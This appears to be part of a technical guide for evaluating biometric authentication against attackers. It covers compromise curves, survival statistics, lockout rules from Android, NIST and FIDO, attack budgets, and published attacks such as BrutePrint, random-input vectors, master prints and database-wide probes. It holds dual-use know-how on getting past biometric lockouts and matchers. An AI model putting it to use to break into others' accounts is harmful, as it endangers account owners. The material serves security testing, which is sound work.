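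The curve can also miss learning that carries over between accounts. By the time the attacker in the example reaches the twentieth account, they have practiced on the other 19 for about 150 tries, but the log still records the next try as the first. Testers should record the order in which they attack accounts and check whether later accounts take fewer tries to break.

### Accounts that leave the test early

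An account may not get its full ten tries because a volunteer goes home or a phone stops working for reasons unrelated to the attack. Suppose two of the 16 unbroken accounts leave the test after the fifth try, and the same two accounts as before break on the seventh. Excluding the two that left gives 6 broken accounts out of 18, or 33.3%. Counting them as unbroken gives 6 out of 20, or 30%, but nobody knows whether they would have stayed unbroken through the tenth try.

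*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) gives the standard solution. The estimate uses each account for as long as it was under attack. After five tries, 80% of accounts are unbroken. Of the 14 that then face the sixth and seventh tries, 12 remain unbroken. The estimated share unbroken after seven tries is 80% × 12/14, or 68.6%, so C(7) is 31.4%. If no accounts are missing, the method gives the ordinary C(k).

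Discarding incomplete runs can distort the estimate much more than it does in this small example. Kaplan and Meier describe a test in which 100 items run for two years, of which 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. Another 1,000 items run for only one year, and 750 fail. If the tester drops the 250 that were still working when their test ended, the short test contributes only failures, and the estimated two-year survival rate is 15 out of 850, or 1.8%. Using both groups for the first year and only the original 100 for the second gives an estimate of 12.7%.

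The method assumes that accounts leaving the test are no easier or harder to break than those that stay. Kaplan and Meier warned that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". If the tester abandons accounts that look hopeless, those left are easier than average and the estimated C(k) will be too high. It will be too low if volunteers drop out when the attack seems to be getting close. Testers should therefore log the reason for every departure. They can also calculate the extreme cases. Here, C(7) is 30% if neither missing account would have broken and 40% if both would have.

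The estimate also stops at the tenth try, because all 14 remaining accounts leave the test after it. Without a further assumption, C(20) could be anything from 30% to 100%.

### A lockout is a result

A permanent lockout also stops an account's tries early, but it rules out any later compromise. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial on medical statistics, distinguishes missing observations from competing events. The event of interest may still happen unseen after a patient leaves a study, but a competing event, such as death in a study of cancer diagnosis, prevents it from ever happening. A permanent lockout is therefore a competing event, whereas an account whose owner goes home has missing observations, because it could still have been compromised on the next try.

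*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) compares a simple proportion with a Kaplan-Meier estimate, using five patients who have hip replacements. One dies after three years, one needs the hip replaced again after five, another dies after seven, and two reach ten years with the hip intact. One patient in five needed another operation, which is 20%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 25%, because the patient who died at three years is no longer counted when the failure occurs at five, leaving one failure among four patients.

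Lockouts can inflate C(k) in the same way. Suppose the service in the 20-account test notices suspicious activity and permanently locks eight of the 16 unbroken accounts after the fifth try. Two of the other eight break on the seventh. Treating the locked accounts as missing gives an unbroken share of 80% × 6/8, or 60%, and so a C(7) of 40%. But the attacker broke only six of the 20 accounts, so the tested system's C(7) is 30%. If the service had locked every account after five failures, the last two breaks would not have happened and the curve would have stayed at 20%.

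The error grows with the number of lockouts. In a Danish register of 84,843 hip replacements, Ranstam and colleagues found that treating deaths as missing raised the estimated five-year failure rate only from 4.1% to 4.3%. By ten years, when more patients had died, it raised the estimate from 7.2% to 8.5%. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* suggests considering a method for competing events when they are at least as common as the event of interest. A system that locks after a few failures will easily meet that condition, since it may lock most of the accounts it protects.

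A tester may still want to know how the matcher would perform without the lockout, for example because the maker plans to relax it. The best way to find out is to run a separate test with the lockout switched off and label the curve as "no lockout". The Kaplan-Meier figure of 40% estimates this performance only if the locked accounts were no easier or harder to break than the others, which is doubtful when the service chose which ones to lock.

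If a lock is temporary, the account returns to the test when the lock ends. The tester keeps numbering tries from where they stopped and logs the delay, so the lock makes the attack take longer but does not change the curve plotted against tries.

### BEAT's success rate and efficiency

The BEAT report D4.6 reduces an attack's results to two numbers. One is the success rate, which Galbally and colleagues define as the number of accounts broken divided by the number attacked. A rate below 1% means low danger, 1% to 10% means medium and above 10% means high. The 20-account test has a success rate of 30%, well into the high band.

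This success rate is C(k) at the last try, which is one point on the compromise curve. If the tester stops after one try, the same attack scores 10%, on the boundary between medium and high. After two tries it scores 15%. A success rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of tries allowed. The number of accounts also matters. With only 20, each broken account adds 5%, so the attack can be rated low only if it breaks none.

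The second number, efficiency, is meant to measure speed. D4.6 describes it as the average number of comparisons needed to break an account. If each try in the example is one comparison, the six broken accounts took 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 7 comparisons, an average of 3.7. An average below 10 is rated "very fast", and one above 500 "slow".

D4.6 defines efficiency in words as the average number of comparisons per broken account, but its printed formula inverts this, dividing broken accounts by total comparisons to give 6/22, or 0.27. D4.6 also says that a higher efficiency means a faster attack, which fits the formula, but its speed bands fit the verbal definition. As a result, an attack that takes 1,000 comparisons per account has an efficiency of 0.001 under the formula and falls in the very fast band. Testers should report the average, labelled "comparisons per broken account", and avoid the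 word "efficiency".

Even with the formula corrected, the average is easy to misread. It covers only the accounts the attack broke, so it leaves out the 140 tries spent on the other 14. The attack therefore counts as "very fast" even though 70% of accounts withstood it. A stronger attack can also appear slower. If another attack broke the same six accounts on the same tries and four more on the tenth try, its success rate would be 50% instead of 30%, but its average would be 6.2 comparisons instead of 3.7.

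The average also depends on what counts as a try. If each try in the example were a transaction allowing up to three comparisons, the attacker would use all three in every failed transaction and one to three in each successful one. The average would then be between 9 and 11 comparisons, a range that spans the boundary between "very fast" and "fast".

The tester can measure effort across the whole campaign by dividing all 162 tries by the six broken accounts, which gives 27 tries per broken account. Unlike BEAT's average, this figure includes the tries on accounts the attacker never broke, but it also depends on when the attacker gives up. An attacker who stopped after two tries per account would have broken three accounts with 38 tries, or about 13 tries per broken account.

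## Choosing the attack budget

A compromise curve rises with the number of tries the attacker gets. In the 20-account test, the attacker had broken 10% of accounts after one try and 30% after seven. Before using either figure to describe the product, the tester has to decide how many tries a real attacker would have. The attack budget is the tries, time, money and access that the test allows. For live tries, the deployed system's rules determine most of the budget, because a lockout limits even an attacker with plenty of time and money.

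### From a lockout rule to 150 tries

Suppose a phone demands the PIN after five failed tries, and the owner's next successful unlock sets the counter back to zero. Someone who lives with the owner picks up the phone once a day and makes five tries. The owner later unlocks it as usual, which gives the attacker five more the next day. Over 30 days, the budget is

5 tries per reset × 30 resets = 150 tries

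The phone's specification would mention only the five.

An attacker's chance of success over 150 tries depends on which fingers they present. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* sets a FAR of 1 in 50,000 for fingerprint and face unlock. If the attacker tries a different finger each time, which would take 15 people, the constant-risk formula gives 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^150, or about 0.3%. An attacker with only their own ten fingers gains little by repeating them, so their chance stays closer to 0.02%.

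A fake copied from the owner works far better. Android's strongest class of biometrics is allowed a spoof acceptance rate of up to 7%. If every try on every account had a 7% chance of succeeding, 150 tries per account would break nearly 100% of accounts (1 − 0.93^150). Under the beta model, with the same 7% average but large differences between accounts (a = 0.07 and b = 0.93), they would break about 33%. We can't tell from the spoof rate alone which figure is closer.

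The attacker may prefer to stop at four tries a day, since a fifth failure brings up a PIN prompt that the owner might notice. This lowers the budget to 120 tries, but the beta figure only falls from 33% to 32%. The budget rises to 450 tries in the same month if the attacker is a colleague who can reach the phone after three of the owner's unlocks each day.

### What current rules allow

Makers of compatible Android phones must follow a compatibility document from the Android Open Source Project. It requires a phone to ask for the PIN, pattern or password after at most 20 failed biometric tries, with at least 90 seconds of enforced waiting. It also strongly recommends a 30-second pause after five failures. For the two weaker classes of biometrics, the phone must ask for the PIN or a biometric of the strongest class after three failures or four idle hours. The strongest class is exempt, but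 the owner must still enter the PIN at least every 72 hours.

Android counts a failure only if the sensor captured a sample of adequate quality, so a blurred or partial presentation doesn't count toward the limit. The tester should log these uncounted presentations, since the attacker may learn from them, and check whether rejections by the spoof detector count as failures.

The US government's current guideline is NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. It is part of a standard finalised in July 2025, which replaced a withdrawn draft of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024). The guideline allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has fake detection that meets NIST's requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, and it must disable the biometric after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with fake detection. At the minimum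 delay, an attacker making all 100 tries waits only 45 minutes in total. NIST also recommends that a successful login reset the failure count. It permits biometrics only together with a physical device, so the attacker also needs the victim's phone or security key.

The table shows the most that each rule permits, assuming one reset a day in the last column.

| Rule | Tries without a reset | Tries in 30 days with daily resets |
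| --- | --- | --- |
| Example phone | 5 | 150 |
| Android, weaker classes | 3 | 90 |
| Android, strongest class | 20 | 600 |
| NIST, without qualifying fake detection | 50 | 1,500 |
| NIST, with qualifying fake detection | 100 | 3,000 |

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026), a review draft from May, limits the attacker's chance of success instead of the number of tries. At certification level 2, the chance P that a brute-force attack succeeds within t days must satisfy

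P(t) ≤ maximum of 170/10,000 and (12t + 16)/10,000

The level 2 ceiling is 1.7% for the first 12.8 days and rises to 3.76% by day 30. Level 1 uses 24t instead of 12t, so its ceiling starts to rise after 6.4 days. For a biometric, the maker multiplies the FAR by the number of tries, so at a FAR of 1 in 50,000, level 2 permits 850 tries in the first 12.8 days and 1,880 by day 30.

This calculation assumes an attacker who brings an unlimited number of "friends" to try their own fingers or faces. The maker of a more accurate matcher may allow more tries, because each friend is less likely to match. The limit for the first 12.8 days is 170 tries at a FAR of 1 in 10,000 and 850 at 1 in 50,000. But an attacker with a fake of the owner's finger gets the extra tries too, and a low FAR does little to stop a good copy. With the beta model used above, raising the limit from 170 tries to 850 raises the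 share of accounts broken by fakes from 33% to 40%.

The FIDO Alliance calls its limits "way too lax" and says it set them to accommodate the PIN settings of some phones. It recommends allowing three failures without a delay, then requiring a 30-second wait before the fourth try and doubling the wait each time. Without resets, an attacker would get only 19 tries in 30 days. If the owner's unlock resets the delay, an attacker who has the phone for ten minutes a day gets seven tries per visit, or 210 in 30 days. A tester who looked only at the delays would therefore underestimate the budget by a factor of about 11.

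For products seeking level 3 certification, the FIDO Alliance expects the limit to come from an attack-potential calculation, and says this limit will probably be stricter than the one the formula gives.

For remote face checks, the FIDO Alliance sets a simpler limit of five transactions, with no time window or rule for resets. The tester has to ask the provider whether the five apply to a session, a day, a device or an identity document. An attacker who can get five more transactions by starting a new session has a much larger budget than one who only ever gets five with a victim's passport.

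### More fingers, more sensors, more accounts

As with Touch ID, each extra finger that the owner enrols gives a stranger another chance to match. The FIDO Alliance calculates the combined rate as

combined FAR = 1 − (1 − FAR for one finger)^B

where B is the maximum number of enrolled fingers. The combined rate may not exceed 1 in 10,000, which limits how many fingers a maker can certify. If the maker doesn't do this calculation, the limit is one.

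| FAR for one finger | Most fingers allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 75,000 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

FIDO's product database lists the FAR for one finger, so a tester who uses that figure has to apply the formula first. With five fingers enrolled, the chance that at least one of 150 strangers' fingers unlocks the example phone rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. The formula doesn't apply to fakes in the same way, because a copy of the owner's thumb still matches only the thumb. Extra enrolled fingers help an attacker who uses fakes by making it more likely that a print left on a glass came from a finger the phone accepts.

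A second sensor can give an attacker more tries. When an Android phone locks a biometric after too many failures, it must also lock any biometrics of a weaker class, but locking others of the same class is only recommended. A phone with face and fingerprint unlock in the strongest class could therefore allow 20 tries at each, or 40 in total. NIST permits a different biometric as the fallback after a lockout, which also gives the attacker more tries.

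If the fallback is a PIN, the attacker can also get into the account by guessing it. FIDO's formula allows 170 guesses at a four-digit PIN before the ceiling starts to rise, which gives the attacker a 1.7% chance of success if the PIN is random. A biometric test can leave the PIN out, but the report should then describe the result as the risk from the biometric alone.

The budget also grows with the number of accounts the attacker can reach. In the remote identity check specified earlier, the attacker had a list of 200 people, so five transactions per person make 1,000. For certification at its higher level, the FIDO Alliance requires remote face checks to have a FAR below 1 in 3,000. At exactly that rate, 1,000 transactions by strangers who don't try to resemble anyone would have a 28% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. The chance for any single person on the list is under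 0.2%. The report should give both the budget per account and the total across accounts, since a customer cares about one account and a provider is concerned with all of them.

### When the stated limit fails

A written limit is only useful if the product enforces it. In *BrutePrint*, Chen and He (2023) tested the limits on failed fingerprint attempts on ten phones running Android 8 to 11, HarmonyOS 2 or iOS 14. The stated limits for unlocking the screen ranged from 5 to 50 failures. On all eight Android and HarmonyOS phones, flaws in how the software counted failures or enforced the lockout allowed unlimited tries. On the two iPhones, which had the older Touch ID sensor, the researchers made 15 tries instead of the permitted five.

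The attacker needed the phone for hours and had to open its back and connect equipment that cost about $15. The researchers could replace the sensor's fingerprint images on every phone they tested except the iPhones, which encrypt them. They carried out the whole process on one phone, a OnePlus 7 Pro, which accepted 71% of 200 images of the enrolled finger that they had converted from another sensor's style.

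For six of the phones, Chen and He estimated that unlocking would take an average of 2.9 to 13.9 hours with one finger enrolled, and about 40 minutes to 2.8 hours with the maximum number enrolled. They calculated these times from the FAR and the speed of the attack, assuming that every try had the same chance of success, so the real times could be longer if that chance differs between owners. The evidence that the attempt limits failed is stronger, because they tested this directly on each phone.

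They also found that apps shared a failure counter with the screen lock. Someone who could already unlock the screen could reset the count for certain apps and keep trying to get into them. In a test of a payment app, the attacker may therefore be the one who resets the counter by unlocking the screen.

Chen and He proposed limiting the number of cancelled tries and encrypting the link from the sensor. Their results can't show whether a current phone has these protections. Before the main test, the tester should count the failed tries the device actually permits, including those that end in an error message, and report any difference from the stated limit.

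### Fixed, costed and open-ended budgets

A fixed budget allows the same number of tries against every product, which makes results easy to compare. Android's test protocol, for example, has testers make at least ten tries on each of at least ten people. But the number isn't based on how the product will be used. Testers who stop at ten tries need a model to predict what happens at 150 tries.

Certification can leave the same gap. The FIDO Alliance recommends switching off rate limiting while a laboratory tests a biometric component, and deals with the limit in a separate certification of the whole device. This is sensible for measuring acceptance rates, because the laboratory doesn't have to wait out lockouts. But the customer then has to combine an acceptance rate from one evaluation with a limit from another to estimate how many accounts a persistent attacker would break into.

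A costed budget starts with the attacker's money and time, which determine the number of tries. Suppose an attacker has $600 for materials, enough for three realistic masks at $200 each or 300 printed photographs at $2 each. If one mask in three works and one photograph in 200 does, the photographs give about a 78% chance of at least one success, against 70% for the masks (assuming independent tries). With a fixed budget of three tries, the masks would have ranked far ahead. The masks are also the better choice if the product locks after five failures and nothing resets it, so the tester has to apply the lockout and the cost limit together.

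In an open-ended test, the evaluator keeps looking for a way in until they find one or give up. In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, Bringer (2024) objected to a NIST draft that relied on a standard presentation attack test. He argued that such tests miss the weaknesses of the best current products, and that security evaluations work better because the evaluator concentrates on finding vulnerabilities. In the final guideline, NIST recommends the standard test together with security evaluation methods.

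In an open-ended test, one success after three weeks doesn't give a compromise curve, and if the evaluator finds nothing, how much that means depends on how hard they looked. The evaluator should at least report the hours spent, the number of tries and the reason for stopping.

### When a rejected try costs more

A costed budget needs a price for each try, and the prices may differ. A rejected login can use up the lockout allowance, alert the owner or lead a service to block the attacker's device. An accepted one may cost only a minute. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, studied this problem for image classifiers, such as the filters that social networks use to catch explicit pictures. In terms of logins, their formula is

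total cost = rejected tries × c* + accepted tries × 1

where c* is the cost of a rejected try relative to an accepted one. If c* is 1, the formula simply counts tries.

One paper gives the example of an attacker on X, formerly Twitter, who can post 2,400 times a day but loses the account after about ten rule violations. Ordinary attacks trigger the filter on about half their posts, so the attacker loses an account about every 20 posts. Earlier researchers designed "stealthy" attacks that trigger the filter much less often. One of these makes about a million unflagged posts for every 100 flagged ones. The attacker loses ten accounts to the flagged posts, but needs about 400 more to make the unflagged posts if they open a new account whenever the daily limit runs out. Counting only the flagged posts would therefore understate the number of accounts this attack needs by a factor of roughly forty.

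In a biometric test, accepted tries before a break come mostly from rehearsals, in which the attacker logs in under their own name to learn how the service responds. Here are two invented attacks that each end up breaking one account:

| | Rejected tries | Accepted rehearsals | Total cost if c* = 10 | Total cost if c* = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 40 | 60 | 460 | 2,060 |
| Attack B | 10 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

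Attack A uses less of the budget if a rejection counts for less than 28 times as much as a rehearsal, and Attack B uses less above that ratio. Testers should therefore log rejected and accepted tries separately, so that readers who use different weights can calculate their own totals.

An attacker can also adapt the attack to the different costs of accepted and rejected tries. A common method searches for the boundary between accepted and rejected images by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and about half of these tries are rejected. When rejections cost more, Salmani and colleagues take smaller steps from the accepted side. With c* at 1,000, halving cost about 2.5 times as much as their method. A tester who runs an attack designed for equal costs and applies the actual costs afterwards will overstate the total cost to a sensible attacker.

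### How much practice to allow

Lockouts hardly limit practice tries, because an attacker who buys the same model of phone knows its PIN and can use it to reset the counter at will. The practice budget therefore depends on time, materials and patience. At 30 seconds per try, the figure that Android's protocol uses, a 40-hour week allows 4,800 practice tries. Software that runs on the attacker's own computer could allow millions.

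Android's protocol lets testers practise in a calibration phase. For face unlock, the tester moves each kind of fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees, up, down and to both sides, until it leaves the camera's view. The main test uses the position that unlocks the phone most reliably. If the fake stays in view up to 30 degrees in each direction, one pass covers 49 positions. Testers may also vary the lighting or bend a printed photograph. The Android Open Source Project sets no limit on this phase, and the spoof acceptance rate excludes tries made during it. Two laboratories could therefore follow the protocol and still report different rates because one practised for an afternoon and the other for a month.

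It is usually best to let the attacker practise freely up to a stated limit, freeze what they have learned, and then give them a fixed number of live tries on accounts they haven't practised on. If the attacker also learns from live failures, the tester freezes only what they know when the live tries begin. Repeating the test with no practice, one day and one week shows how much practice helps. If a week brings no improvement over a day, the attacker has either run out of ideas or spent the extra time on the wrong ones.

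Practice budgets measured in expert-days go out of date. The Common Criteria ratings described earlier give points for the attacker's skill and time, based on a person doing the work. If an AI coding agent can write the necessary software in an afternoon when an expert would need two weeks, the attack becomes much easier but keeps its old rating. An agent that can work unattended also makes it easier to keep trying, which matters most when each try has a small chance of success.

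AI tools don't shorten a 30-second lockout or make silicone set faster, so budgets for live tries at a sensor should go out of date more slowly than budgets for work that AI can speed up. The report should list the practice tries, computing costs, materials and hours of human work separately, with the date and the tools used. A later reader can then update the parts that now take less time or money without repeating the whole test.

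### Reporting several budgets

No single budget suits a thief, a flatmate and a fraud ring. The tester should choose several before the test, name them after the situations they represent, and read the compromise curve at each one. For the example phone, the models used above give these predictions:

| Budget | Live tries per account | Strangers' fingers, FAR of 1 in 50,000 | Fakes, accounts alike at 7% | Fakes, beta model |
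| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sitting with a stolen phone | 5 | 0.01% | 30% | 15% |
| One sitting at Android's maximum | 20 | 0.04% | 77% | 23% |
| Thirty days in the same home | 150 | 0.3% | Nearly 100% | 33% |
| Thirty days at Android's maximum | 600 | 1.2% | Nearly 100% | 39% |
| Lockout fails | 10,000 | 18% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

In a real report, the tester should replace as many of these predictions as possible with measurements. Making 150 tries on each of ten accounts takes about 12.5 hours at 30 seconds per try with rate limiting off, so the tester has little reason to extrapolate from ten tries to 150. The tester should also run a few accounts with every limit switched on, because the normal settings may include defences that recognise related tries. Making 10,000 tries on each of ten accounts would take about 830 hours by hand, so that row will usually have to remain a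 prediction.

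## Measuring attackers who retry without learning

An adaptive attacker who breaks 45% of accounts in ten tries may have learned a lot from the failures, or nothing at all. Ten tries usually break more accounts than one, even if the attacker ignores every answer. To find out how much learning adds, the tester runs a retrying attacker with the same budget and subtracts one curve from the other:

effect of learning at k tries = C(k) for the adaptive attacker − C(k) for the retrying attacker

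The retrying attacker works through a list of tries fixed before the first live one and stops when one succeeds. The subtraction isolates learning only if the two attackers are otherwise the same. Here is an invented test with two possible baselines:

| Attacker | C(1) | C(10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries with random inputs | 1% | 5% |
| Retries with guesses based on other people's data, likeliest first | 15% | 38% |
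| Starts with the same guesses, then adapts | 15% | 45% |

The adaptive attacker gains 40 percentage points over random inputs, of which 33 come from data the attacker had before starting and 7 come from learning. To isolate the effect of learning, the adaptive attacker and the attacker who retries without learning therefore need the same data, practice and first guess. Comparing C(1), the value of each curve at the first try, is a useful check on this, because neither attacker has had an answer to learn from yet. If the two values differ by more than chance would explain, the attackers differ in something besides learning.

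The two attackers should also face comparable accounts. In a software test, both can attack the same accounts if the tester restores the failure counters and templates in between. Otherwise, the tester can divide the accounts between them at random. The retrying attacker has to use the same list in the same order on every account, since reordering it after a success would be a form of learning.

### Random inputs

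The least informed attacker submits random numbers. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) found that these often succeed at a higher rate than a stranger's face or voice.

The researchers rebuilt authentication systems for faces, voices, walking and touchscreen swipes. For each system, they trained four kinds of classifier: a neural network, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), and two support vector machines, which separate two groups of examples with either a flat or a curved boundary. They then submitted a million random feature vectors to each user's classifier and counted how many it accepted. In 9 of the 16 combinations of system and classifier, the classifiers accepted random vectors more often than other people's samples. The random forest for faces did worst, accepting 3% of other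 people's samples and 78% of random vectors.

The attacker in this test saw only "accept" or "reject" and needed to know only the number of features the system used and their range. But the attacker had to submit feature vectors directly to the matcher, which a person in front of a phone can't do.

Random inputs succeed so often because a classifier can accept large regions of the feature space that contain no real samples. Suppose a system has a single feature between 0 and 1, and all the owner's samples fall below 0.5 while everyone else's fall above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 makes no errors on either group, but it accepts half of all random inputs. Real systems have many more features, and people's samples occupy a tiny part of the space. In the face system, which has 512 features, the region spanned by one user's samples filled about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the space. Training penalises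 a classifier for putting a real sample on the wrong side of the boundary, but not for accepting the empty space around it. The random forest accepted most of that empty space.

An attacker who has to submit an image instead of a feature vector can get very different results. Zhao and colleagues also tried 100,000 images of random coloured pixels on the face systems:

| Face classifier | Other people's samples accepted | Random vectors accepted | Random images accepted |
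| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, flat boundary | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Random forest | 3% | 78% | 2% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |

The random forest was the weakest against vectors and the strongest against images. Feature extraction turns random images into vectors that all lie in one tiny region, so the attack's success depends on whether the classifier happens to accept that region. The tests also omitted the step that finds and aligns a face in the picture. A product that requires this step would probably reject these images before they reached the classifier.

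#### From an acceptance rate to a curve

Random inputs are the only kind of attack for which the constant-risk formula holds exactly on each account, because each input is drawn independently and the classifier doesn't change. The tester can measure each account's acceptance rate with automated tries, apply the formula to each account, and average the results.

Averaging the accounts' acceptance rates before applying the formula gives the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues say that an attacker would need fewer than two tries on average against the face system with the 78% rate, which is true if all accounts are alike. In their voice results, accounts varied widely. The random forest accepted about 1% of random vectors on average over 118 users, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user, about half for another and 30% for a third. If the other 115 accounts never accepted any, ten tries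 at each account would break three accounts, or 2.5%. Applying the formula to the 1% average would give nearly 10%.

#### Closing the empty space

Zhao and colleagues address this by adding artificial examples to the training data. They draw random vectors from a beta distribution that depends on the owner's average for each feature, and label them as someone else's. Accepting these vectors now counts as an error, so the classifier learns a tighter boundary around the owner's real samples. This cut the random forest's 78% to practically zero and left its error rate on real people at 3%. In 14 of the 16 combinations, random vectors now succeeded less often than other people's samples. The exceptions were the flat-boundary classifiers for faces and voices.

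The added vectors did little to reduce acceptance of random images, because almost none fell in the region where vectors from random images fall. The researchers also had to add examples made from random images, which cut acceptance of such images to 3% or less for all four face classifiers.

If a matcher accepts only samples close to a stored template, its acceptance region includes much less of the space that contains no real samples. In a simulation by the same researchers, a matcher of this kind accepted almost no random vectors, although it made more errors on real users than the trained classifiers did. Testers therefore need to know which kind of matcher the product uses. If it trains a separate classifier for each user, a random-input test takes little effort and may reveal a serious weakness. An acceptance rate near zero rules out only the crudest attack, so the tester still needs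 a stronger baseline.

### Guesses in order of likelihood

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim may still know a lot about people in general. Such an attacker can start with the biometric sample most likely to match a random account, just as someone guessing a PIN starts with 1234.

In 2017, Roy, Memon and Ross introduced the MasterPrint, a partial fingerprint, real or artificial, that happens to match many people. Many phone sensors are smaller than a fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a match with any one of them. Each stored print gives the attacker another chance, and a small patch of ridges is less distinctive than a whole finger. Other researchers later made "master faces" on the same principle. How well these faces work depends heavily on what the attacker practised on. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* found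 that master faces made with one recognition model matched about as often as ordinary strangers' faces when tried against a different one. A tester who uses such fakes should say whether the attacker made them with a copy of the target's matcher.

The best list accounts for overlap between the accounts that different guesses open. Suppose that, among 100 practice accounts, guess A opens 12, guess B opens 10 and guess C opens 6. A also opens nine of B's ten accounts but none of C's, so A followed by B opens 13 accounts, while A followed by C opens 18. The attacker can measure this overlap during practice, so the list is still fixed before the first live try.

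#### Five behavioural and voice systems

In *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks*, Habib, Khan and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of making such a list. They trained four kinds of classifier on each of five types of public data: touchscreen swipes, typing rhythm, mouse movement, walking and voice. The attacker used data from half the people in each dataset to attack the other half, and then the halves swapped roles. The attacker had no samples from the victim and saw only whether each attempt was accepted, but knew which features the system used and any password that protected the account.

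The oldest of the four attacks, MasterKey, dates from 2011. It first submits the population average and then moves away from it in fixed steps. This works well on people who behave like the average and poorly on everyone else. A second attack draws random samples from a bell curve around the average and has the same weakness. The third, K-means++, also starts at the average but tends to choose each later guess far from the earlier ones, so it covers more of the population. Habib and colleagues' own attack, Hypervolume, sorts the population into clusters, finds regions where several people's behaviour overlaps, and starts with the most promising cluster.

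None of these attacks uses the system's answers except to stop after a success. K-means++ bases each new guess on where the earlier ones were, but the attacker could write out the whole list before submitting any of them.

The table shows Hypervolume's results against one of the four classifiers, a support vector machine. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts other people as often as it wrongly rejects the owner.

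| Biometric | Equal error rate | Accounts broken after 1 try | After 5 tries | After 10 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice | 3% | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| Typing | 7% | 14% | 52% | 57% |
| Walking | 11% | 31% | 61% | 77% |
| Swipes | 23% | 43% | 92% | At least 92% |
| Mouse | 29% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who had never heard the victims broke into half the accounts on a voice system within ten tries, even though the system's equal error rate was 3%. A typing system was weaker than the voice system on the first try and far weaker after five, but by the tenth it had nearly stopped losing accounts, while the voice system was still losing them. Neither the equal error rate nor the first-try results would have been enough to predict this.

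These systems made each decision from one sample, whereas products often combine several. The swipe system's original designers reported an equal error rate of 4% when they combined eight swipes, compared with 23% for one swipe here. The break rates for swipes and mouse movements may therefore be much higher than for a finished product.

#### What the shape of the curve says

Averaged over all the biometrics and classifiers, Hypervolume broke 37% of accounts on the first try, 67% by the fifth and 77% by the tenth. If every try had broken 37% of the remaining accounts, the totals would have been 90% by the fifth try and 99% by the tenth. The share of remaining accounts broken per try fell to about 15% over tries two to five and about 7% over tries six to ten.

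The break rate falls partly because the easy accounts break first, as described earlier, and partly because the attacker's list has its best guesses at the top. An adaptive attacker who starts with the same list will also have a falling break rate, so the important question is whether it falls more slowly than the baseline's.

The strongest baseline varies by system. Hypervolume was the best of the four overall, with the second-best attack at 19%, 49% and 60% after one, five and ten tries. But against one voice classifier, K-means++ broke on average 20 percentage points more accounts than Hypervolume over the first 20 tries. A tester who had run only Hypervolume there could have attributed up to 20 points of an adaptive attacker's success to learning, when a better fixed list would have achieved the same. It is worth running two or three lists and measuring the effect of learning against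 the best of them.

#### When the system watches for retries

Working through a list can also expose the attacker. An owner whom the system wrongly rejects usually tries again in much the same way, while an attacker using K-means++ switches to a completely different style of typing or walking. Habib and colleagues built a detector that measures how far two or three consecutive samples are from each other and from the owner's usual behaviour. On average, it caught 94% of the attacks and mistook 3% of the owner's samples for attacks.

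Such a detector can't protect accounts that an attacker breaks into on the first try. The researchers left mouse movement out of this test because two tries were enough to break into at least 90% of the accounts it protected. An attacker who knows about the detector could also take smaller steps, as MasterKey does, but would then need more tries. If a product has a defence like this, the tester should run both the retrying and the adaptive attacker with the defence switched on, since it may stop one much sooner than the other.

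### One guess against a whole database

An attacker who wants access to any account, no matter whose, can compare a single sample with everybody at once. An office door that opens for any employee makes this comparison automatically. In *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025) calculate how many samples, or probes, such an attacker needs. They assume the attacker doesn't adapt, which lets them give one answer for all kinds of biometrics.

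A probe fails to match any one person with probability 1 − FMR. If matches with different people are independent, it fails to match all N people in the database with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance that it matches at least one of them is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With 1,000 people and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, p is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or 9.5%. The chance that m separate probes all fail is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to one half gives the median number of probes before the first success:

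m = ln 2 / (−N × ln(1 − FMR)) ≈ 0.693 / (N × FMR)

In the example this is 6.9, so the attacker has a better than even chance after seven probes. The table gives the median for other cases:

| People in the database | FMR of 1 in 10,000 | FMR of 1 in 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,932 | 693,147 |
| 10 | 694 | 69,315 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 694 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 7 |

Making the matcher 100 times more accurate has the same effect as making the database 100 times smaller. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (Durbet and Lafourcade, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the result in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of probes. It concludes that a system with an FMR of 1 in 1 million offers fewer than 10 bits of security, or about 1,000 probes, once it has more than 10 users. But the paper's own formula gives about 69,000 probes, or 16 bits, for 10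 users, and security falls to 10 bits only at about 680 users.

#### The same attack through a login page

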